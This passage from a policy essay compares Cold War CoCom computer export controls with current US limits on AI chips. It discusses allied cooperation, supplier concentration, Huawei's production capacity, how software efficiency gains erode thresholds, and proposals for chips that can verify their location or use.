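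It is less clear how far the allies have adopted the limits in their own laws. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions that the United States offered in December 2024 to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted controls in line with its own. Both countries are major suppliers of chipmaking machines, and they have cooperated mainly on controlling those machines. This cooperation is good evidence of agreement on keeping production technology from China, but it does not show that either country has a TPP limit for finished chips.

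The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on countries outside the alliance. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The bureau made an exception for companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting. It also said it might impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerated evasion. The Battle Act of 1951 contained a similar threat, which the United States never carried out.

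Agencies of the same government can disagree, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department did in 1984 when they gave different accounts of CoCom's text. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November 2026 rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

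### A market with few suppliers

Dozens of companies made small computers in 1984, so the Soviet Union could look for sellers outside CoCom. The three makers of AI chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues compare, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, are all American, so a buyer refused by the US government could not simply turn from NVIDIA to AMD, even though AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than NVIDIA's on 16-bit numbers.

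Huawei, China's main alternative to NVIDIA, makes the best Chinese AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful. Under the foreign availability procedure that freed the PC AT from export controls in 1989, exporters could have cited the 910C to argue for releasing the H200. They would have had more trouble showing that Huawei could supply enough chips. Its production capacity was 5.3 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2025 and is forecast to be 2.2 per cent in 2027.

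A Soviet engineer could learn a good deal from one smuggled VAX, but a company training a large model needs thousands of chips. This difference helps explain why a limit on AI chips can matter even when a comparable chip exists. The need for so many chips also makes diversion easier to notice, though diversion still happens.

The supply of AI hardware may not stay concentrated. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although American controls were meant to hold China's production at 14 or 16 nanometres. Chinese companies also make high-bandwidth memory and had planned to ship a newer generation by 2026. Ansari thinks that controls on AI hardware are practical while manufacturing is concentrated, and that this period is already narrowing.

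### Whether a threshold can keep its value

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that every threshold is imperfect but think one can still work. They judge that the October 2023 limits covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the rules. The smuggling suggests that buyers could no longer get what they wanted from a product just below the limit. However, NVIDIA designed the H20 after that revision and the US government later restricted it, which complicates this inference.

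Aarne and Petrie also expect governments to monitor the limits and renegotiate them. They think home computers could never train the most powerful models efficiently enough to matter, so a government could exempt most consumer graphics cards while limiting their use in large clusters. CoCom's members made a similar decision when they released millions of 8-bit computers from export controls.

Software improvements pose the strongest challenge. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a buyer needs only a tenth as many chips, even though the export limit has not changed. Ansari lists such gains among the main threats to controls based on computing power, along with methods for spreading a training run over many sites. He also points out that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly when developers double the computing power used for leading models about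 every six months.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same methods usually help the developers with the most chips. If a method makes every chip ten times as useful, a company with B300s keeps its advantage over one with H20s. Developers with more computing power can use their better models to defend against weaker models. This argument is strongest if export controls are meant to preserve a lead.

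It works less well for keeping a particular ability out of an adversary's hands. A model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous after someone else trains a better one. Whether defences improve in time depends on the danger. Aarne and Petrie themselves accept that even small amounts of computing power could turn out to pose a serious threat.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the gap in chips will last, because restrictions encourage a country to develop its own products, find more efficient methods and evade the rules. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and used software to make up for the slower connections between chips. This is good evidence against the effectiveness of the 2022 limit on connections, but weaker evidence against that of limits on processing speed, because the H800 had nearly all the relevant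 processing speed of an H100.

Britain banned the export of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still reached Europe and the United States. Designs and skilled workers can spread over decades. A buyer of AI chips, however, needs a large and continuing supply within a few years, while the chips are still competitive, so a control that only delays delivery may be more useful for AI chips than it was for textile machinery.

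Ansari, like Aarne and Petrie, suggests that thresholds could be supplemented by chips that can prove where they are or what they are doing. In the 1970s the US government wanted sellers to visit exported computers every month for much the same reason. A device on the chip could make such checks practical for thousands of machines. Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, by which time Chinese manufacturers may depend less on foreign chips.
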